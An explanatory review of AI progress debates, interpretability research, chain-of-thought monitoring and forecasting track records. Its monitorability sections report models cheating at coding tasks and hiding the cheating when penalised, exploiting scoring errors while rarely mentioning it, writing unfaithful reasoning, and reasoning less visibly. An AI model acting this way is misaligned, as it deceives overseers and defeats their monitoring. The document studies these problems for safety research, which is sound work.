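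Cindy Wu objected on social media that a system can improve a score only after someone has defined it. She thinks most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a model cannot cheat. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as prediction error on unseen text or the time a model takes to master a new video game. Improvements also tend to spread beyond the task they were made for. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

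Improving the data might still require experts in every field. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested this by comparing public training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and machine-written text. Ordinary AI researchers can do that work, so an automated researcher presumably could too. The study covers only pretraining on public data, so it gives little evidence about the practice tasks that companies now pay specialists to write.

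Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can verify a proof with little computation, while a new training method may need a large run before anyone knows whether it works at full size. Learning on the job, which Patel himself found missing, also takes months to test. Automated researchers would presumably first improve whatever they could test quickly. The success of reasoning models suggests that this could include a great deal, but the reliance on quick tests makes his step from AI research to expertise in every field less secure than his forecast for AI research itself.

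### Erdil, Kokotajlo and a fixed stock of chips

In a discussion with Kokotajlo on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil said their main difference was over the "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps finding more efficient software while the supply of chips and real-world data barely changes. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as slow learning to "melt away" soon afterwards.

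Erdil objects that the loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements in efficiency, and that there is little evidence that it would. He does not claim that it must fail. METR's assessment barely addresses this objection. Anthropic's training computation kept growing over the past year, though no faster than before, so the year did not test what AI can do with a fixed supply of chips. One doubling of the pace also does not show whether *r* would stay above 1 for the next ten doublings in efficiency.

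The best reply to Erdil is that new chips could sustain a loop that would fade if it relied on software alone. The world's stock of AI chips still more than doubles each year. Very rapid progress is therefore more likely than the 10 to 20 per cent he gives for the software-only case, but its pace would also depend on factories and power stations, which are much harder to speed up than code. According to Patel's summary, Erdil sees around a 20 per cent chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029.

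For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

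## Can people understand how advanced systems reach their answers?

If AI takes over more of the work of building AI, people will need a way to check how it does that work. Legibility is how well people can see and understand how a system reaches its outputs. It matters less when people can check the output itself. For example, a mathematician can accept a proof without knowing how the model found it. But few jobs produce output that is so easy to check, and sometimes the law may also require an explanation, as when a bank uses a model to assess mortgages.

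People want several things from legibility. A rejected loan applicant wants an explanation of one decision. The bank wants to predict how the model will treat unusual applicants, such as someone who is paid in shares. A regulator may want assurance that the model has no hidden aim, such as steering customers towards loans they will struggle to repay. Assurance is the hardest to provide because it means showing that something is absent. Success at one does not guarantee the others. For example, someone who has read a chess program's entire source code may still have no quicker way to predict its next move than to run it.

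### Why a network is harder to read than a program

A programmer who writes a mortgage calculator gives its parts names such as "income", separates the code for different tasks and leaves comments for colleagues. Training an AI system produces none of these aids, because it does not reward a structure that a person could follow. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that these systems are grown more than they are built. Developers choose the conditions for training but not the structure that results. Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most AI techniques in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from a simple but "less interpretable" process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

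Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by analysing its internal computations. Its first obstacle is that a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, rarely represents just one concept and may respond to several unrelated ones. This happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

Superposition is possible because a model can represent a concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. A thousand neurons allow only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1 ÷ √1000, or 3 per cent. If ten other concepts are active at the same time, they add noise of about √10 × 3 per cent, or 10 per cent, to the model's reading of a concept, which it can tolerate.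 If a thousand are active, the noise is as large as the signal. Superposition is therefore an efficient way to store knowledge as long as only a few concepts matter at once, but it makes the stored concepts very hard to label.

### Finding features and tracing circuits

Researchers try to separate the mixed concepts with a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce for a given text), converts them into a much longer list, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Its training minimises

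|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

where x is the original set of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version and the fᵢ are the entries in the long list. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises the use of many entries at once, with λ setting the balance. As a result, any one passage activates only a few entries, and many of these correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers call them features, and label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. Amodei mentions a feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent.

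A plausible label can be wrong, so researchers also change a feature and observe how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature it had labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Features show which concepts are active in a model, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method for studying that, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a replacement model with 30 million features to imitate parts of the original. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another, dropped the connections that made little difference, and drew a diagram of the rest. The diagram also included error terms for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce,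 which nobody can interpret. Because the diagram describes the replacement rather than Claude, the researchers had to test its predictions on Claude itself.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce Austin. The diagram also showed a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude used the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin alone would not have led to the capital of California.

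### A sum, a rhyme and an invented chess player

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this work for general readers, describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One group of features estimates the size of the answer, while another determines its last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

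When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. There is no sign that Claude was hiding anything. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people, too, often give plausible but false accounts of what influenced their choices.

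The example is a good reason to distrust explanations a model gives after it answers, but a weaker reason to distrust reasoning it writes beforehand, because that text can be part of the calculation.

The team's study of poetry found evidence that a system that outputs one word at a time can still plan ahead. Before Claude began a line that had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This surprised the researchers, who had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found such planning in only about half the poems they examined.

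The researchers also learned something about why models make things up. Claude has a circuit that makes it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch that circuit off. This may happen even when the model has no other information about the person, and it then invents an answer. The researchers could make Claude claim quite consistently that an unknown person called Michael Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the "known answer" features. The explanation also helps predict when models will make things up, since it indicates that invented answers are more likely for half-familiar names.

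Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each diagram took a person a few hours to understand, although the prompts were only tens of words long. This success rate is promising for explaining particular answers but far too low for assurance, because what the model was doing on the other three quarters of the prompts remains unclear.

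### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

Amodei wants interpretability to work like an MRI scan, revealing a model's flaws, including any tendency to deceive people or seek power. In April 2025 he said Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His forecast was more cautious, as he was willing to bet that a true "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates the scan was likely to come several years after the systems for which it was most needed. He wanted more researchers to join the field, and favoured controls on chip exports to China partly because they might allow more time for this work.

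His best evidence that such a scan could work was an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But unlike a real inspector, the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wants to use interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several against deceptive models. He used to believe that looking inside models was the only realistic way to make sure they were not deceiving anyone, because a deceptive system can tell its examiners whatever they want to hear, while faking its internal computations would presumably be harder. In 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind. The tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no independent record of what a model is doing to check them against.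 Models also seem to contain many odd special cases alongside their tidier parts. The most serious problem is that failing to find deception does not show that there is none.

A simple calculation supports both halves of his view. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, and that a scan detects 80 per cent of hidden aims and never gives a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance of a hidden aim falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is a large improvement, but probably not good enough for a model that will run a power grid. If the scan detects only a quarter of hidden aims, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Passing a second check that also detects 80 per cent would reduce the 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent if its failures are unrelated to the scan's, but would not reduce it at all if both checks miss the same models.

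This is why Nanda values a source of evidence that fails in different cases from behavioural tests, even if it is no more accurate. But nobody knows the actual detection rate. To measure it, researchers need models with known hidden aims, and they can be sure only of aims they planted themselves.

### The case that the effort is misguided

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott are much more pessimistic. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare AI models to the weather and the brain, whose behaviour emerges from enormous numbers of weak interactions. They think AI researchers should start with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists forecast rain without following individual molecules and most psychologists explain decisions without adding up the contributions of neurons.

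They also criticise the field's record. Saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that affected a model's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the model's layers with random numbers. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to have a clear role until researchers tested it on different sentences. DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla responsible for one task, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because they had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

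These are fair criticisms of a field that has often announced too much too soon. But the baseline in DeepMind's test was a linear probe, which also reads the model's internal activations. So does representation engineering, the alternative that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend and Hendrycks helped to develop. In a simple version, researchers record a model's activations, h, while it processes honest and dishonest statements, and subtract one average from the other:

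v = average(h for honest statements) − average(h for dishonest statements)

If the activations for a new statement point strongly along the vector v, the model is probably treating the statement as honest. Adding v to the activations can also make the model's answers more honest. These methods don't show how the model constructs a lie, but detecting the lie may be enough for monitoring. Hendrycks and the people he criticises therefore disagree more about how much detail to look for inside models than about whether to look inside them.

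### Can anyone summarise a terabyte?

The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote Hinton, who made a similar point in 2018 when he said that if simple rules were enough for a program to recognise pedestrians, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

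The premise is almost certainly right about complete descriptions. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, and no paragraph could specify how a model would respond to every possible input. But an explanation of one answer does not have to describe the whole model. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is short, and the experiment with California confirmed that it was at least part of the explanation. A summary can also leave out nearly everything and still be useful, as when an engineer predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without knowing where any molecule is. The weather, their own example, is a complex system that people forecast quite well for several days.

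One person doesn't have to hold the full account of a model in their head. Nobody knows all of medicine, but doctors can look up the part they need. For a model, someone would first have to catalogue its features. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read through 30 million features and more than 8,000 years for a billion. Researchers already use AI to label features for this reason, but then they have to trust the AI's labels.

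Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject the pessimism more directly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They require such an explanation to describe causes inside the model and to make claims that an experiment could disprove. The Dallas diagram meets that standard. It is not yet known whether most of a model's behaviour has such an explanation. A success rate of one in four does not settle the question, since the failures could be due to the models or to the tools.

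The limits of summaries matter most when people want assurance that a model is safe. A summary is short because it leaves out exceptions, and a dangerous flaw may well be an exception. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. Someone who has only a summary of a mortgage model, for example, could know that it favours high incomes but not how it treats an applicant who is paid in shares.

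### Marcus's preference for explicit symbols

In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), Marcus listed a lack of transparency among ten limits of deep learning. He would rather avoid the problem by combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, an approach he has long favoured. People can read a rule, trace its use in a particular decision, and correct it if it is wrong. The programs that models wrote to describe the ARC games had the same advantage.

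Explicit symbols make a system easier to explain, but they help less in showing that it will work as intended. Large conventional programs contain flaws that go unnoticed for years, even though people can inspect every line. In a hybrid system, the neural part would remain just as opaque, and if it also writes the rules, people can read them but can't see why it wrote them. Marcus's approach also has a drawback in performance, since the purely symbolic system described earlier scored far below the best language models on the ARC puzzles. A bank might accept weaker performance in exchange for mortgage decisions it can explain, because the relevant facts fit on a form, but nobody knows how to write explicit rules for most of what people use language models to do.

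### What looking inside has achieved since

Both Amodei's hopes and Hendrycks's dismissal now look somewhat exaggerated. In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using whatever methods help with a specific problem. By early 2026 Google had begun using probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models. Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes.

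Interpretability has also contributed to checks before release. When Anthropic studied misconduct by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it found that features associated with concealment were active during some episodes in which the written reasoning was ambiguous. This gave examiners a second source of evidence, beyond the text, about behaviour that had already aroused suspicion, which is the kind of contribution Nanda had in mind. It is also a return on research whose returns Hendrycks and Hiscott called "roughly nonexistent".

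A scan that reliably finds most of a model's problems is still far off. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, concluded in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning. If that is right, Anthropic's target of developing such a scan still looks distant, with about a year left to meet it.

### Reasoning in plain sight

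Reasoning models offered a second route to legibility. A person or another AI system can read the chain of thought without knowing anything about features or circuits.

A technical reason to take this text seriously is that a calculation too long for the model's layers has to pass through the text, where people can see it. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each performing one step of a calculation. In a standard design, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only through the token that the model writes. The model can therefore perform about 100 steps in a row without writing anything, and up to a million with a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens.

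*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called reading a model's chain of thought a new and fragile opportunity. It recommended that developers monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but accepted that some misbehaviour would escape notice. Hendrycks and Nanda both signed the paper despite their disagreement about features and circuits. Pachocki, Bengio and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed.

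Monitoring is a more modest aim than full legibility, because people can detect misbehaviour without understanding the reasoning behind it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

Early results were encouraging. In March 2025 OpenAI reported on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. A monitor that could read the model's chain of thought caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* later found a similar advantage across a wider range of tests. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought usually revealed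 more.

The March study also showed why the opportunity was fragile. When OpenAI penalised the model for writing about cheating, the model learned not to mention it but often still cheated. Developers who use the chain of thought as evidence therefore have to avoid training it to look good.

### Hints that models did not mention

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can miss influences on the answer that the model didn't write down. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Anthropic found both faithful and unfaithful examples in Claude. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, its internal features matched the steps it wrote. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, its written working sometimes described a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace. When someone suggested an answer, Claude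 sometimes worked backwards from it and wrote made-up steps that led there.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how common this was in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. After correcting for switches that would have happened by chance, the researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so lack of space did not explain the omissions. In a further experiment, models learned to exploit errors in a scoring system on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in most of the test environments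 they mentioned this on less than 2 per cent.

These figures are a problem for anyone who wants a full explanation of an answer, because a chain of thought that omits the deciding reason may mislead more than no explanation at all. They matter less for monitoring, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without any working and so had little reason to mention the hint. Later in 2025, METR repeated the experiment with much harder hints, which the model had to do some calculation to use. In these cases the chain of thought almost always showed that the model was using the hint.

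The two results are consistent. A chain of thought is unreliable evidence about influences that a model can act on without effort, such as a prejudice or a professor's opinion, but much better evidence about anything that requires long calculation. A plan to sabotage a complicated project seemed likely to require such calculation, and so to show up in the chain of thought, as long as models could not do the planning without writing it down.

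### Visible reasoning is becoming less informative

That condition has weakened during 2026, though evidence from March was still encouraging. OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling the form or content of their chains of thought when asked to. Larger models were somewhat better, but the ability fell quickly with more training after pretraining or with longer reasoning. OpenAI took this as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

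The mood changed after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers said the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. This was awkward for Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper that urged developers to track such changes. To its credit, OpenAI published the unfavourable results, but it was relying on the chain of thought to monitor Astra and had no equally good alternative.

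In November Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, including Pachocki, investigated the causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models can reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control one, since both abilities should make monitoring harder. Models became better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their perplexity fell. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction error in a scaling law. Chinchilla's error of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

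The finding links legibility to scaling, because the same fall in prediction error that optimists cite as evidence of progress also seems to make the chain of thought less necessary. A plausible reason is that people often write down a conclusion without the steps that led to it, so a model that predicts their text well has to work through some of those steps without writing them out. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures.

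OpenAI found that some changes in network design have a similar effect. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends its results through the same layers several times for each token. If a model with 100 layers used them four times, it could perform about 400 steps before writing a token, instead of 100.

Wang's team also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This seems to conflict with the reassuring finding from March that more training reduced this control. The effect presumably depends on the kind of training, and if so, the March result was never a safe basis for predictions about later models. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, and one that can control its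 chain of thought may have no reason to do so. They still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion independently. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews and published research to assess how people's ability to oversee AI might decline. The institute then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many were weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control, when asked, over what their reasoning shows. The institute's results carry extra weight because it does not sell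 models, tested those of several companies, and had said in advance what it expected to find.

Models will probably always need to write out their reasoning for the hardest tasks, since those get harder as the models improve. This offers limited comfort, because safety depends on whether a model can plan something harmful without writing out its reasoning, and a given harmful plan does not become more difficult when models learn to prove harder theorems. Each improvement in unwritten reasoning therefore brings more such plans within reach.

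The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before reading the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty after reading it. If a yes-or-no answer starts at even odds, the uncertainty is one bit. If reading the reasoning always moves the odds to nine to one, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplies about 0.53 bits. The method does not use a monitor's verdict as a reward, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy the monitor. The team tested it on three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three.

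This is the year's most hopeful result on the subject, though recovering what researchers deliberately removed may be easier than preventing what happens during the training of a leading model. The reward also has a gap, because a text can let readers predict a model's output without describing how the model produced it. In the addition example, anyone who reads the schoolbook method for 36 + 59 can predict the answer, 95, but Claude did not use that method.

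### Legibility and expectations of progress

People's views on legibility are hard to predict from their views on progress. Amodei and Hendrycks both expect AI to advance quickly. Hendrycks led a team that proposed a definition of AGI in October 2025 and judged GPT-5 to be more than halfway to meeting it. Yet Amodei has made mechanistic interpretability central to his company's work, while Hendrycks wants the field to receive fewer resources. Pachocki expects machines considerably smarter than people, and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) opens with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand".

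Marcus and Hendrycks agree that neural networks are opaque, but Marcus is far less optimistic about what the networks can achieve and sees their opacity as one more reason to build something else. Hendrycks thinks the opacity comes with the complexity that makes them powerful, so a legible replacement might not work as well.

The experiments give some support to both camps. Claude planned its rhymes in advance, which is evidence against the view that a language model only ever looks one word ahead. Its method of addition fits Marcus's view better, because the model had seen the general rule explained many times but combined estimates and remembered digits instead. An optimist can reply that this method gave the right answer.

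The pace of progress affects whether legibility will arrive in time. If full automation comes in 2040, Erdil's median forecast, then a working "MRI" for AI would arrive five years earlier even at the later end of Amodei's range. If Kokotajlo is right about 2027, developers will have to rely on the tools they have now, the most useful of which is getting worse.

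## How the forecasts and bets of each side have turned out

A reader who cannot judge between forecasts as far apart as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's might at least compare how well each side has predicted so far. That takes some care, because many predictions about AI are too vague to judge right or wrong.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about AI would agree, once the date has passed, on whether it came true. It needs a clearly described event, a deadline and someone to settle doubtful cases. In October 2026 the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its forecasts for the coming year with "AGI 2027". The report gave no definition of AGI with this forecast, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could mark it a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gives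 its expert panel a definition: AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date for such AI is 2050.

The usual score for a probability forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions, put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so their squared error was (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. A forecast of 50 per cent would have given an error of 0.25. If no AI had reached the standard, the superforecasters' error would have been about 0.0005.

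One terrible score does not prove that someone forecasts badly, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Over many questions, though, the method rewards honesty. If the true chance is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging.

### The 2022 tournament

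The Olympiad forecast comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other. *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not, and the institute has since studied why.

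By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the questions. The table, from its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened on four questions about AI.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
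| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters made larger errors on every question. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a figure about 65 times higher for the experts than for the superforecasters. All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so they weren't independent, and this ratio overstates the evidence for the experts. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of two or three.

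The same optimism made the experts' forecasts on green technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. So the AI experts may have scored better partly because people tend to be hopeful about their own subject, and in AI the more hopeful forecasts happened to be more accurate.

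Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but the typical individual did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend.

### What forecasters expected after 2022

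The institute has since recruited a standing panel, LEAP, which includes 339 experts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's early forecasts with what happened. Most panellists expected the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, admits that he also underestimated progress. He predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions, but the score had reached 94 per cent by September.

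AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

Todd concludes that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised in six months usually arrived in six to eighteen. This understates the error of Elon Musk, who said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Todd's comparison also mostly covers things that were growing fast. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in employment and national output by now.

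The panel has noticed its errors. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that by spring 2026 its members expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Ajeya Cotra made her forecasts for 2026 in January, and by March her figure for the time horizon was clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she first counted that prediction as wrong, then found it was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

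### Pinker on the next model

Alexander accuses Pinker of having thought, at every stage since GPT-2 was new in 2019, that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. If that is a fair account of Pinker's view in 2019, GPT-3 disproved it within about a year.

In June 2022, on Aaronson's blog, Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making silly mistakes. Nine months later, GPT-4 answered the questions at issue. Pinker's forecast was a miss, although he gave no date or probability.

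In February 2023, Pinker told the *Harvard Gazette*, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." He had noticed that the AI of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He was wrong by METR's measure, since the time horizon grew about 200-fold over the next three years. But someone who doubts that AI will improve exponentially may still expect it to improve, so Alexander's summary goes further than this quotation.

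### Marcus's lists and bets

Marcus has done more than most sceptics to make his views checkable. Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet of $100,000, later raised to $500,000, against AGI by 2029. AI would have to pass three of five tests: following a film, following a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* offered another bet, against Musk's forecast of human-superior AGI by the end of 2025. Musk took neither bet, but Marcus would have won the one on 2025.

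On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks it covers. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it cannot. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide. At those odds, Brundage expects to come out ahead only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91 per cent. The two warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

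The choice of tasks matters more than the odds. Three of the ten are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and making a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these, because he would lose even if it did the other seven perfectly. AI's mathematical results from 2026 may help him, but the judges would have to accept a proof as a scientific discovery and decide how much of the work the AI did.

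In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. They also gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would achieve more than two items on a list by Marcus before 2030. The two forecasts are compatible because AI must achieve much more for Brundage to win the bet. The bet still has about a year to run.

Marcus's less formal predictions have done worse. The wall he predicted in 2022 did not appear, for reasons related to his view of what language models lack. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of lesser problems.

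### The bet about a fox wearing lipstick

The AI bet that Alexander is known for winning was with Vitor, a commenter on his blog, rather than with Marcus. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could not follow detailed instructions. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems, while Vitor thought they reflected a basic limitation of AI. They agreed on five prompts, and Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten images for three of the five.

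Three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won, with three pictures out of five correct. Readers protested, and a company that labels data for AI developers asked its staff to mark the pictures. They accepted one. In January 2024 they accepted two from a newer model. ChatGPT got all five right on the last day of the bet, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, accepted the result. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes the whole episode, including the premature claim of victory.

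Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast of a few months was much too short. The episode also shows that even an honest person can mark his own predictions too generously.

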